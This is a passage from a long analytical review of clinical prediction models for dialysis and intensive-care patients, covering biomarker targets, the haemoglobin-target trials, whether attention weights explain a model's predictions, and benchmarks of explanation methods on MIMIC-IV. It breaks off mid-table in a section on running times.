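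Low albumin has more possible causes than abnormal creatinine or urea, so the same value can call for different treatments. Besides inflammation and excess fluid, the causes include poor nutrition and the loss of albumin in the fluid that peritoneal dialysis patients drain. Ma and colleagues cite a Dutch study whose title attributes the link between albumin and death in dialysis patients partly to inflammation and not to malnutrition. If that is right, a high-protein diet might do little for many patients with low albumin.

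Curing an infection would raise albumin and help the patient, whereas an albumin infusion would raise albumin but leave the inflammation in place. Neither the instruction to raise albumin above 32 nor a large weight on albumin indicates which treatment to choose.

### Haemoglobin: the association and the trials

Researchers have run large randomised trials on haemoglobin, so we don't have to rely on reasoning about possible causes. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in red blood cells. People with kidney disease often have too little of it because their kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red-cell production. Doctors can replace the hormone with drugs called erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs).

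In AICare's data, haemoglobin averaged 111.4 grams per litre at visits followed by death within a year and 114.6 at the others. Ma and colleagues support their target of 114 with earlier studies in which dialysis patients with low haemoglobin died more often. But in the same paragraph they cite a guideline that advises against using ESAs to keep haemoglobin above 110, and they don't explain how doctors should reach 114 without these drugs.

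Four trials compared a higher target with a lower one. The earliest, *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values* (Besarab and colleagues, 1998), studied haemodialysis patients with heart disease and set targets for haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells. A haematocrit of 42 per cent corresponds to roughly 140 grams of haemoglobin per litre, and 30 per cent to roughly 100.

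The other three trials, CHOIR, CREATE and TREAT, enrolled people with chronic kidney disease who were not on dialysis. CHOIR was published as *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease* (2006), CREATE as *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006), and TREAT as *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009). In TREAT, the comparison group received a placebo, and an ESA only if their haemoglobin fell below 90.

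In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in the higher-target group. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Trial | Patients | Higher and lower target | Main outcome | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besarab and colleagues | 1,265 | Haematocrit 42% and 30% | Death or heart attack | 1.28 (1.06–1.56) |
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 135 and 113 g/L | Death, heart attack, stroke or hospital stay for heart failure | 1.34 (1.03–1.74) |
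| CREATE | 603 | 130–150 and 105–115 g/L | Cardiovascular events | 0.78 (0.53–1.14) |
| TREAT | 4,038 | About 130 g/L and placebo | Death or cardiovascular events | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) |

The first row uses the full results filed with the US Food and Drug Administration, which include 32 more patients than the 1998 article. The investigators stopped that trial early because a benefit had become very unlikely. In CHOIR, 125 patients in the higher-target group had one of the listed events, compared with 97 in the lower-target group. CREATE was too small to rule out either a substantial benefit or a modest harm. TREAT found no clear difference in its main outcome, but strokes were almost twice as common with the drug (ratio 1.92, interval 1.38 to 2.68). Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that for many people this risk would outweigh the benefits.

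*The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) combined the 1998 trial with eight later ones and found more blood clots and deaths with higher targets. Observational studies had suggested the opposite.

In the 1998 trial, patients with higher haematocrits died less often within each group, yet the group assigned to the higher target did worse. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* (Birnie, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) describes a secondary analysis of CHOIR that similarly linked failure to reach the target with worse outcomes. A likely reason is that inflammation and other illnesses weaken the response to ESAs, so patients whose haemoglobin rises easily tend to be healthier already. A network trained on either group in the 1998 trial could learn to associate high haemoglobin with low risk. It would predict well, and its curve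 might look much like AICare's.

These trials show that a biomarker's association with survival can be a poor guide to the effect of raising it. They also undermine the haemoglobin verdict in AICare's table, where the target counts as consistent because it is close to the range for healthy people. The trials tested aiming for that range and found no clear benefit and some harm. They don't show that a haemoglobin of 114 is harmful, because CHOIR's lower target was 113 and none of the four trials studied peritoneal dialysis patients.

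The current international guideline makes the same distinction. *Executive Summary of the KDIGO 2026 Clinical Practice Guideline* (Babitt, Berns and colleagues, 2026) notes that anaemia often accompanies earlier death but that "association does not prove causation". ESAs modestly improve quality of life and reduce the need for transfusions, but trials have not shown other benefits. For adults on these drugs, the guideline recommends a haemoglobin of no more than 115, and typically between 100 and 115. To follow both this guideline and AICare's table, a doctor would have to keep an ESA-treated patient's haemoglobin between 114 and 115, which is unrealistic because haemoglobin fluctuates too much.

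The effect of raising haemoglobin also depends on how doctors do it. Babitt and colleagues describe PIVOTAL, a trial in haemodialysis patients who were already taking ESAs. Patients who received generous doses of intravenous iron had fewer deaths and cardiovascular events, and needed less of the ESA, than those who received iron only when their stores ran low. Babitt and colleagues are uncertain whether the benefit came from the iron itself, the lower ESA doses or something else. Iron and ESAs can both raise haemoglobin but may affect survival differently, so a haemoglobin target alone isn't enough to choose a treatment.

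### What the curves can be used for

In the published article, Ma and colleagues call their observations preliminary and warn that doctors should not put them into practice without further validation in larger prospective studies. The preprint's passage on future trials lacks this warning. But the article's conclusion still describes the recommended values as "instrumental in helping clinicians devise personalized treatment plans". A doctor who read only the conclusion and the table of targets could easily miss the warning.

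The curves can still suggest what to study. Ma and colleagues say they know of no earlier research on whether chloride directly affects survival in peritoneal dialysis. Their curve suggests that low chloride deserves attention, perhaps because it can result from vomiting or eating too little. Researchers could first check whether the association appears in other hospitals and persists among patients with similar nutrition and inflammation. If so, they would still need to choose a treatment before testing whether it helps patients.

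Birnie and colleagues show what that last step involves when the only data are medical records. They used records of 8,628 British haemodialysis patients to imitate a trial of haemoglobin targets. They set rules for adjusting the dose of an ESA under each target, then copied every patient's record for each target and stopped following a copy once the patient's actual dose broke its rules. They gave extra weight to the remaining patients who resembled those no longer followed in earlier haemoglobin levels, drug doses and signs of inflammation.

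A target of 105–125 led to about the same mortality as one of 95–115, with a ratio of 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12). For a target of 125–145, the ratio changed from 0.95 before the weighting, a possible slight benefit, to 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54) after it, a possible harm. The 1.20 is fragile, because limiting the largest weights moved it back towards 1, and only 8 per cent of patients were still following the higher target after eight months. But the change of direction shows how much the estimated effect can depend on which patients receive which treatment. AICare lacks the treatment data needed to make such an adjustment.

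A biomarker that the model relies on can also prompt a doctor to look for a cause. The predicted risk for one patient in the paper, a 46-year-old woman, rose from 31.6 to 50.4 per cent between September 2014 and March 2015. Her CO₂ combining power, which reflects the bicarbonate in the blood, had fallen from 25.0 to 18.7, and her potassium from 4.55 to 3.11. AICare gave high weights to both. She died in May 2015 of a sudden heart attack and inadequate dialysis, after dialysis fluid had leaked from her abdomen.

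According to the table of targets, her doctors should have raised her CO₂ combining power to at least 25. Bicarbonate tablets might have done that, and making her blood less acidic might have helped her, but the leak would have remained. If the high weight had instead led her doctors to ask why the value was falling, they might have found the leak. Used this way, the weight only has to identify the right biomarker, and the doctors can base treatment on what they find.

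## Attention over hospital notes: whether different weights give the same prediction

A doctor can use a weight to find the right cause only if the weight marks an input that the model relied on. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on networks that process text. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) ran such tests on softmax attention weights over the words in hospital notes. They checked whether the prediction was most sensitive to the heavily weighted words, and whether very different weights would have given the same prediction.

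### Five tasks and three encoders

Three of the tasks used notes from MIMIC-III. The networks had to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days of leaving intensive care, whether they would die within a year, and which of 25 acute conditions they had. The other two tasks used records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at Massachusetts General Hospital, and the networks had to predict readmission for complications within 30 days. The notes averaged between 2,600 and 3,900 words per patient.

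Every network turns each word into a list of numbers, its state, and averages the states using the attention weights. With hₜ for the state at word t and θ for the output coefficients:

probability = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …))

The networks differ in the encoder, the part that produces the states. The projection encoder computes each state from a single word, and the convolutional encoder uses windows of up to seven words. The third encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a relative of the GRU that processes the note in both directions, so any state can contain information from any word.

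The table gives the AUROC and then the AUPRC. The last two columns come from an experiment, described below, that replaced the attention weights with scores from a logistic regression.

| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM, no attention | LSTM, attention | Replaced after training | Replaced during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.22 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.69 / 0.26 | 0.71 / 0.29 |
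| Death within a year | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.83 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.41 | 0.82 / 0.42 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.66 / 0.18 | 0.79 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.38 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 / 0.32 | 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.24 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.78 / 0.29 |
| Acute conditions | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.81 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.56 |

Attention raised the LSTM's AUROC by 8 to 13 points, but only to about the level of a logistic regression on word counts, whose coefficients a doctor could read directly.

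### Weights compared with gradients

Jain and colleagues ranked words by weight and by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Ranges in the table cover the averages for patients with and without the outcome.

| Task | LSTM | Projection encoder |
|---|---|---|
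| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 |
| Knee complications | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 |
| Hip complications | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 |
| Acute conditions | 0.24 | 0.89 |

The two rankings agree on 62 per cent of word pairs at a τ of 0.24 and on almost 95 per cent at 0.89, compared with 50 per cent by chance. All the correlations were statistically significant, but this means little because even a τ of 0.03 would be significant in notes of 3,900 words.

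The formulas for the gradients suggest why the encoders differ. The study followed the procedure of Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, who held the attention weights fixed when they calculated gradients. Leaving out a factor common to all words, the gradient for word t is:

projection encoder: αₜ × (effect of word t on its own state)

LSTM: sum over all positions j of αⱼ × (effect of word t on state j)

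Suppose a note has three words with attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first word affects only its own state, with an effect of 0.5, so its gradient is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The third word affects all three states through the LSTM, with an effect of 1 on each, so its gradient is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1. The third word has the smallest weight but almost three times the influence of the first.

With the projection encoder, the weight is a factor in the gradient, so some agreement between them is guaranteed. Jain and Wallace therefore also deleted words one at a time and measured how the prediction changed. The weights again matched these changes better with the projection encoder than with the LSTM, with τ about 0.375 higher on average across their datasets. Jain and Wallace caution that neither gradients nor deletions give the true importance of a word, and that thousands of irrelevant words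 can lower τ. But on most datasets, gradients and deletions agreed with each other more closely than either did with the LSTM's weights, so irrelevant words are probably not the full explanation.

### Shuffled, adversarial and substituted weights

In the next experiment, Jain and colleagues changed only the weights and kept the states fixed. They shuffled each note's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the prediction almost unchanged. With all three encoders, most predictions barely changed. In one example, adversarial weights emphasised different words in a note about a patient with respiratory failure, and the output went from 0.694 to 0.699. Jain and colleagues concluded that one cannot say a model made a prediction because it attended to certain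 words.

Most of the accuracy gain from attention probably comes from averaging over the whole note, which would explain how attention can help so much even if the particular weights matter so little. Without attention, an LSTM probably has to carry information through thousands of steps to the end of the note.

Adversarial weights also worked with the projection encoder, so mixing between words can't be the only reason they exist. Another reason is that thousands of weights produce a single number. The three-biomarker example for AICare shows this on a small scale. The weights were 0.40 for diastolic pressure, 0.35 for albumin and 0.25 for C-reactive protein, and the biomarkers' own scores were 0.4, 2.0 and 0.6, for a total of 1.01. Weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.71 give the same total, but C-reactive protein now has the largest weight. Albumin's weight, however, must stay between 0.29 and 0.38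 to give this total, because no other biomarker has a score near 2.0. Different weights can therefore give the same prediction even when the weight on the most influential input is almost fixed.

This may be why one task in Jain and Wallace was an exception. When a network detected diabetes from a discharge summary, shuffling the attention weights changed its prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words were near-certain signs of diabetes. Changing the weight on a biomarker far outside its usual range might similarly have a large effect on the prediction.

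Jain and colleagues replaced the LSTM's attention weights with weights derived from a logistic regression trained on word counts. They took the absolute value of each word's coefficient and passed these values through a softmax, so a word's score before the softmax is the same regardless of context. They considered the resulting loss of accuracy insignificant in most tasks, but the AUPRC for acute conditions fell from 0.58 to 0.48. Most of that loss disappeared when they trained the network with the substituted weights from the start, although these weights often differed considerably from learned attention.

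So a network can learn to work about equally well with either ranking of the words, and we can't tell from its accuracy which ranking is the better explanation. But substitution is a milder challenge than shuffling, because the logistic regression also picks out predictive words.

### Removing inputs until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that a weight reflects the importance of the state it multiplies, rather than of the original word. Their networks sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. To remove a state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to one.

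In networks that use recurrent encoders and put the final weights on sentences, one study compared removing the top-weighted sentence with removing a random one. Neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90 per cent of documents. The top sentence may still have mattered, because other sentences can support the same decision. For example, a document about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

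They then removed states in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and repeated this in order of gradient. In every network whose encoder mixed neighbouring inputs, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. With a recurrent encoder over words, they often had to remove a large fraction of the document, including many states with small weights, before the decision changed.

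Fewer removals were needed to change a decision when each state could include only nearby words, and far fewer were needed with no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients or better. But random removals also changed decisions sooner in these networks, so part of the drop reflects less robust decisions. For networks with weights on individual words, dropping the recurrent encoder also lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points.

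### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations with gradients but disputed what the adversarial weights show, for two reasons. First, the component that computes the weights is trained with the rest of the network, so the trained network may be unable to produce weights that a researcher inserts by hand. Second, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights separately for each text. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is one number, so the search has a great deal of freedom to find different weights that give the same prediction.

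Their other objection was that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may provide one explanation among several, and finding another does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the LSTM with equal weights on all words, because attention can't explain a network that does not need it. On two news datasets, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones, and they dropped both datasets from the later tests.

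They also trained eight networks from different random starts to see how much the weights vary without adversarial training. The weights were stable on single sentences from film reviews but varied widely on discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis. Adversarial weights are less remarkable where ordinary retraining also changes the weights. This only answers the objection that attention is unusually easy to manipulate; a doctor would still have reason to distrust an explanation that changed after routine retraining.

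The diagnostic test imposed the LSTM's weights on a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
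| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simpler network more than the weights it learned for itself. The adversarial weights in the last row came from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions with different weights. It minimised:

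difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On diabetes, one such network kept the F1 score at 0.775 and changed predictions by only 0.015 on average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its weights and the original's was 0.41, where 0 means identical weights and 0.69 means no overlap. A single trained network can therefore produce alternative weights for every text, but they are less extreme than those found separately for each text.

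The two medical tasks give little support for Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that adversarial weights lack something the original weights contain, which they base on the poor results in the last row. On anaemia, the adversarial weights guided the simpler network as well as the LSTM's weights did, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to an uneven dataset. On diabetes, the guiding weights came from an adversary with a larger λ, whose F1 score had already dropped to 0.690, so it no longer imitated the original well. The film results are more convincing because the adversary there had kept almost all its accuracy.

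### Which conclusions survive

The diagnostic test shows that trained weights contain information about which words are predictive, but not that the LSTM relied on those words, as faithfulness requires. A sensible ranking of words from a medical textbook might also help the simpler network, even though it would not be based on the LSTM.

The argument about exclusivity depends on what a doctor is asking. A second network that reaches the same result with different weights does not undermine an explanation of how the first network calculated it, since two programs can compute the same thing in different ways. But this reply does not justify the usual reading of a display of weights, because doctors mostly need to know whether the prediction depends on a biomarker such as albumin. Jacovi and Goldberg's test for models with identical predictions applies to that question, and weights that differ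 between the two networks fail it. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary matched the original network only approximately and only on the texts they tested, so the two networks might depend on some inputs differently.

Both sides accept that an LSTM's attention weights agree only weakly with gradients, and that very different weights can accompany nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation". But the claim in Jain and Wallace's title is too strong if it means that attention never explains anything, since they had already found better behaviour with simple encoders and in the diabetes task. Neither paper tested the separate question of how convincing the weights look to people.

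### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

These experiments are seven years old and used networks that are small by current standards. The 2021 survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* advised against reading attention weights in medical models as measures of how much each input contributes to a prediction. Researchers still disagree about how much the weights can explain, but recent papers often treat them as something to check or combine with other evidence.

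*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes raw attention weights as insufficient evidence of causal importance and favours experiments that alter parts of the network. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. It redistributes 16 to 24 per cent of the attention in language models and tests whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted.

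Some recent papers still side with the reply. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on legal cases, adopts the argument that attention provides one explanation among several, but also supports it by removing the sentences with the highest weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds attention weights into established explanation methods, and *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) reports good results from weighting attention by gradients.

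*OmniTFT* (2025) presents a model that forecasts vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care. The paper displays the model's attention weights but states that they show "observation priority, not causal importance". It also uses Shapley-based values to measure feature contributions.

### Mixing before weighting

The encoder comparisons suggest that a weight says less about an input when the network has already mixed that input with others. Jain and Wallace proposed this explanation, and Serrano and Smith's results support it. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, tested a related idea, that attention weights are interchangeable when the states they multiply are nearly alike. Write each state as the average state h̄ plus a deviation dₜ. Because the weights add up to one:

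weighted average = h̄ + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

If the deviations are small, the result is close to h̄ whatever the weights are. Mohankumar and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean state, which is 1 when all the states point the same way. For an LSTM on the MIMIC notes, it was 0.46 for anaemia and 0.61 for diabetes, compared with 0.02 for random vectors.

They then trained LSTMs with a penalty for similar states, which lowered these values to 0.09 and 0.08. Accuracy rose from 88.5 to 90.1 per cent on anaemia and fell from 92.3 to 92.0 per cent on diabetes. The correlation between weights and integrated gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.66 on anaemia and from 0.55 to 0.69 on diabetes. Across their datasets, shuffling the weights also changed predictions more than it had without the penalty.

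This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different encoders, because the network was still an LSTM. But states that point in different directions can each contain information from many words, so the experiment made the states less similar but did not necessarily reduce how much they mix information across words. The correlation also fell on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

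### What carries over to biomarkers

The table compares where the networks apply their weights.

| Model | What a weight multiplies | Mixed before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, projection encoder | One word's state | Nothing | Sum, linear output |
| Notes, LSTM | A state that can reflect the whole note | All words | Sum, linear output |
| AdaCare | Today's value of one biomarker | Nothing | GRU |
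| AICare (2023), if its channels are separate | One biomarker's history | Visits | Sum, linear output |
| AICare, current version | A list containing several biomarkers' histories | Visits and biomarkers | Sum, then output |

The 2019 experiments all used text, so any conclusions drawn from them about biomarker models are inferences. The current AICare most resembles the LSTM on notes, so its weights are the most likely to be attached to the wrong biomarker. The 2023 version should do better if its channels are separate. AdaCare applies each weight before any mixing, so the weight on albumin multiplies only albumin.

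However, we can't assume that the projection encoder's good results also hold for AdaCare's weights. In the projection encoder, each word affects the output only through its own weighted state, and a linear layer follows. Neither is true of AdaCare, because Ma and colleagues built it with convolutions and a GRU. The projection encoder also scores each word independently before the softmax normalizes the scores across words, whereas each of AdaCare's weights depends on all the biomarkers.

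Shuffling the weights would mean something different in AdaCare. The networks for notes apply the same output coefficients to every word, so two words with similar states can exchange weights with little effect on the prediction. AdaCare's GRU has separate coefficients for albumin and sodium, so exchanging their weights could change the prediction even if neither weight varied between patients. Sigmoid weights also have no fixed total, so changing them can enlarge or shrink the whole input, and the average state does not cancel out as it does in the formula above.

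A fairer test for AdaCare would replace each patient's weight on every biomarker, such as albumin, with the average weight for that biomarker across patients. If the predictions hardly changed, the model would not depend on the differences in weights that doctors see between patients. AdaCare's published results include a rough counterpart to Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test. Leaving out the biomarker weights made so little difference on the dialysis patients that it is doubtful whether the model needs them there.

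A laboratory record is also much shorter than a hospital note. With 16 biomarkers at one visit, a τ as high as 0.36 between weights and gradients could arise by chance, so researchers would have to average over many patients. The results of removal tests would also depend on which values replace the removed ones.

There seems to be no published experiment that shuffles or removes sigmoid recalibration weights on laboratory values. The closest is in *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026), whose model forecasts patients' next measurements using softmax attention over clinical variables. The model embeds each variable separately, so information from different variables doesn't mix before the model applies the weights. Setting the three largest weights to zero for each prediction and rescaling the rest raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while removing the three smallest instead changed it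 by about 0.00001. For albumin, removing the largest weights raised the error from 0.020 to 0.074.

Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. The result fits the argument about mixing, but the test is easy to pass because removing weights already close to zero can hardly change anything. They did not compare attention with a gradient ranking, which outperformed attention in Serrano and Smith's tests. Joshi and Hauskrecht's weights also depend only on which variables the hospital has measured and how long ago, not on the results. A patient with normal lactate and one with dangerously high lactate would get identical weights if the timing of their tests were the same. AdaCare's weights do respond to the results, which creates indirect effects that this test does not cover.

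## Explanation benchmarks on intensive-care records: gradients compared with weights

Joshi and Hauskrecht found that their forecasts got much worse without the largest attention weights, but they did not check whether gradients would have ranked the variables better. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, a benchmark from March 2026, Fan, Wu and colleagues ran six explanation methods on networks trained on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The six included integrated gradients and a method that multiplies attention weights by gradients.

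### Three tasks and three networks

The models predicted death, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in people with diabetes) and length of stay from diagnosis codes, laboratory results and the times between them. The datasets ranged from 137,778 patients for mortality to 220,853 samples for length of stay. Two of the methods are so slow that Fan and colleagues explained predictions for only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

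They trained three networks for each task: StageNet, a recurrent network that estimates how quickly a patient's condition is changing; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a transformer.

| Network | Death, AUPRC | Ketoacidosis, AUPRC | Length of stay, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StageNet | 0.687 | 0.079 | 0.586 |
| StageAttn | 0.696 | 0.078 | 0.582 |
| Transformer | 0.613 | 0.108 | 0.243 |

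Ketoacidosis was rare, so an AUPRC near 0.1 can still be well above chance, but most alarms at a useful sensitivity would be false. The transformer did badly on length of stay. A doctor would have little use for an explanation of a bad model, even if the explanation is faithful to the model.

### What StageNet's recalibration weights multiply

StageNet contains a squeeze-and-excitation block, so in principle the benchmark could have tested its weights. They would not have told a doctor much about biomarkers, however. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *StageNet*, first pass the whole record through an LSTM, which produces a state for each visit. A convolution then combines the states of several recent visits into a list of "progression patterns", and the block weights these patterns:

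theme = average of the recent states, adjusted for how much the patient's condition has changed

weights = σ(W₁ · ReLU(W₂ · theme))

risk = σ(w · (weights × patterns + current state))

Every pattern that StageNet weights mixes all the biomarkers from several visits, so no weight corresponds to a single biomarker such as albumin or sodium. AdaCare's filter weights have the same problem, but its filters apply directly to laboratory values. StageNet also adds the current LSTM state after the weighting, so the prediction could depend on the entire record even if every weight were zero.

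Gao and colleagues write that researchers use recalibration in medical records mainly to make models interpretable, but their own paper interprets the "stage variation" rather than the recalibration weights. Stage variation is high when the LSTM discards much of what it had stored about the patient. In the same 656 dialysis patients studied in the AdaCare paper, it averaged 0.354 at visits with low predicted risk and 0.437 at visits with high predicted risk. It was highest in patients who died of peritonitis, cardiovascular disease or cerebrovascular disease, and lowest in those who died of cancer. A doctor may be able to use it to recognize that a patient's condition is unstable, but not to identify which biomarker made the model predict a high risk.

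We also can't tell how much the block helps StageNet predict, because Gao and colleagues did not remove it on its own. When they removed the whole convolutional module, which includes the block, the AUPRC on the dialysis data fell from 0.327 to 0.302.

### Attention multiplied by its gradients

The method that did best in the benchmark is usually called Chefer, after its first author. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) call it "myopic" to reduce an attention layer to its weights, because the layer also computes the values that the weights multiply, and other layers then process the result. Their method combines each weight with its effect on the output.

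AICare's output formula shows why multiplying weights by gradients helps. The formula multiplies each feature's weight by that feature's own score and adds the results, so the gradient with respect to albumin's weight is albumin's own score. In the earlier example, weight times gradient is 0.35 × 2.0 = 0.70 for albumin and 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 for diastolic pressure. AICare's display leaves out these contributions.

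A transformer has several attention layers, and each layer has several "heads" with their own weights. A head's weights form a table A, in which each row lists how much one position in the record draws on every other position. PyHealth, the toolkit behind the benchmark, computes the explanation in these steps:

1. Run the network on the patient's record and store every table A.
2. Calculate the gradient G of the output score with respect to every weight in A.
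3. Multiply A by G entry by entry, set negative results to zero and average over the heads. Call the result Ā.
4. Start with a table R in which each position is relevant only to itself. For each layer in turn, replace R with R + Ā × R.
5. Read off the row of R for the position that the network uses for its prediction.

The fourth step traces influence through the layers. If the last visit draws on the tenth, and the tenth drew on the third in an earlier layer, the third visit receives some credit.

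This method is a later version of one that the same three researchers published in 2020. The 2020 version multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of by the attention weight. Chefer and colleagues compute that score by starting from the output and dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. They compared the 2020 method with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices together without using gradients. Rollout gives the same explanation for every outcome and can't distinguish evidence for an outcome from evidence against it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, notes that Chefer's method beat attention-only baselines on both images and text.

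Setting negative results to zero hides information from doctors. If a patient's excellent albumin level has a weight of 0.2 and an own score of −2, its contribution is −0.4, but the method sets it to zero, so the doctor can't distinguish albumin from a biomarker that made no difference.

### Which methods won

Fan and colleagues scored each explanation by combining the two removal measures:

score = comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

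Our dialysis patient's explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.04, which gives a score of 0.24. If sufficiency rose to 0.14, which is much worse, the score would fall only to 0.215. The score therefore mostly reflects comprehensiveness when both measures are small.

The table shows how many times the method in each row beat the method in each column. Three networks and three tasks make nine pairs, but Chefer needs attention layers, so it applies to only six.

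| | Chefer | Integrated gradients | SHAP | DeepLIFT | GIM | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer | – | 4/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/6 | – | 7/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| SHAP | 1/6 | 2/9 | – | 6/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | – | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| GIM | 0/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | – | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| LIME | 1/6 | 0/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | – | 6/9 |

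SHAP here means Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered records. DeepLIFT compares each layer's activity with its activity on a reference input. GIM changes the gradients to account for "self-repair" in attention, which happens when one softmax weight is reduced and the others grow. Their growth can make up for the loss and so hide the first weight's influence.

The best-supported result is that integrated gradients contain information about these networks. They beat random scores in all nine comparisons, which would happen by chance only once in 512 times if the comparisons were independent. The comparisons share tasks and patients, so they aren't fully independent, but the result is still strong.

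Chefer's lead over integrated gradients is much less certain. If the two methods were equally good, Chefer would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time. Win counts also ignore margins, and Fan and colleagues note that integrated gradients came close to the leader whenever they did not rank first. They describe the badly trained transformer for length of stay as Chefer's only exception, but Chefer lost to integrated gradients in two of the six pairs.

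LIME did worse than random scores in three of nine pairs. Fan and colleagues gave it only 200 altered records per patient to estimate a coefficient for every input, which is very little data when the patient's record is long. LIME might do better with more altered records, but it would also take longer.

DeepLIFT also performed worse than random scores three times, each time on a network with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer rules conflict with self-repair.

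### A score for each visit

Chefer's success may be weak evidence that it can identify which biomarkers drive a prediction. In PyHealth's code, StageAttn's attention layer sits between the LSTM and the convolution, and its weights connect time steps. Each time step already combines everything recorded at that visit. PyHealth therefore calculates one Chefer score per visit and copies it to every item in the visit. If our patient's albumin, sodium and C-reactive protein came from the same blood sample, all three would get the same score, so her doctor could see which visit scored highly but not which of the three biomarkers mattered most.

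This copying may even have helped Chefer win, because removing its highest-rated items then mostly removes whole visits. With only albumin removed, the network might still detect the inflammation from C-reactive protein, but removing the entire blood sample removes both markers. Integrated gradients can give each value its own score, so its top-rated items may be scattered over many visits, with related results still in place. Scoring both methods by visit would be fairer.

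According to PyHealth's documentation, when a model predicts survival, the evaluation reverses the order of the scores so that it first removes the values that most reduced the predicted risk of death. This works for integrated gradients, which are signed, but Chefer scores are unsigned, so reversing their order mixes values that reduced the risk with values that had no effect. If the benchmark used this procedure, it put Chefer at a disadvantage for most patients in the mortality task.

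### Running times

Fan and colleagues estimated how long it would take to explain all 137,778 mortality predictions. They gave times in hours for SHAP and LIME and relative speeds for the other two methods, whose times can be calculated from those speeds.

| Method | All patients | One patient |
|---|---|---|
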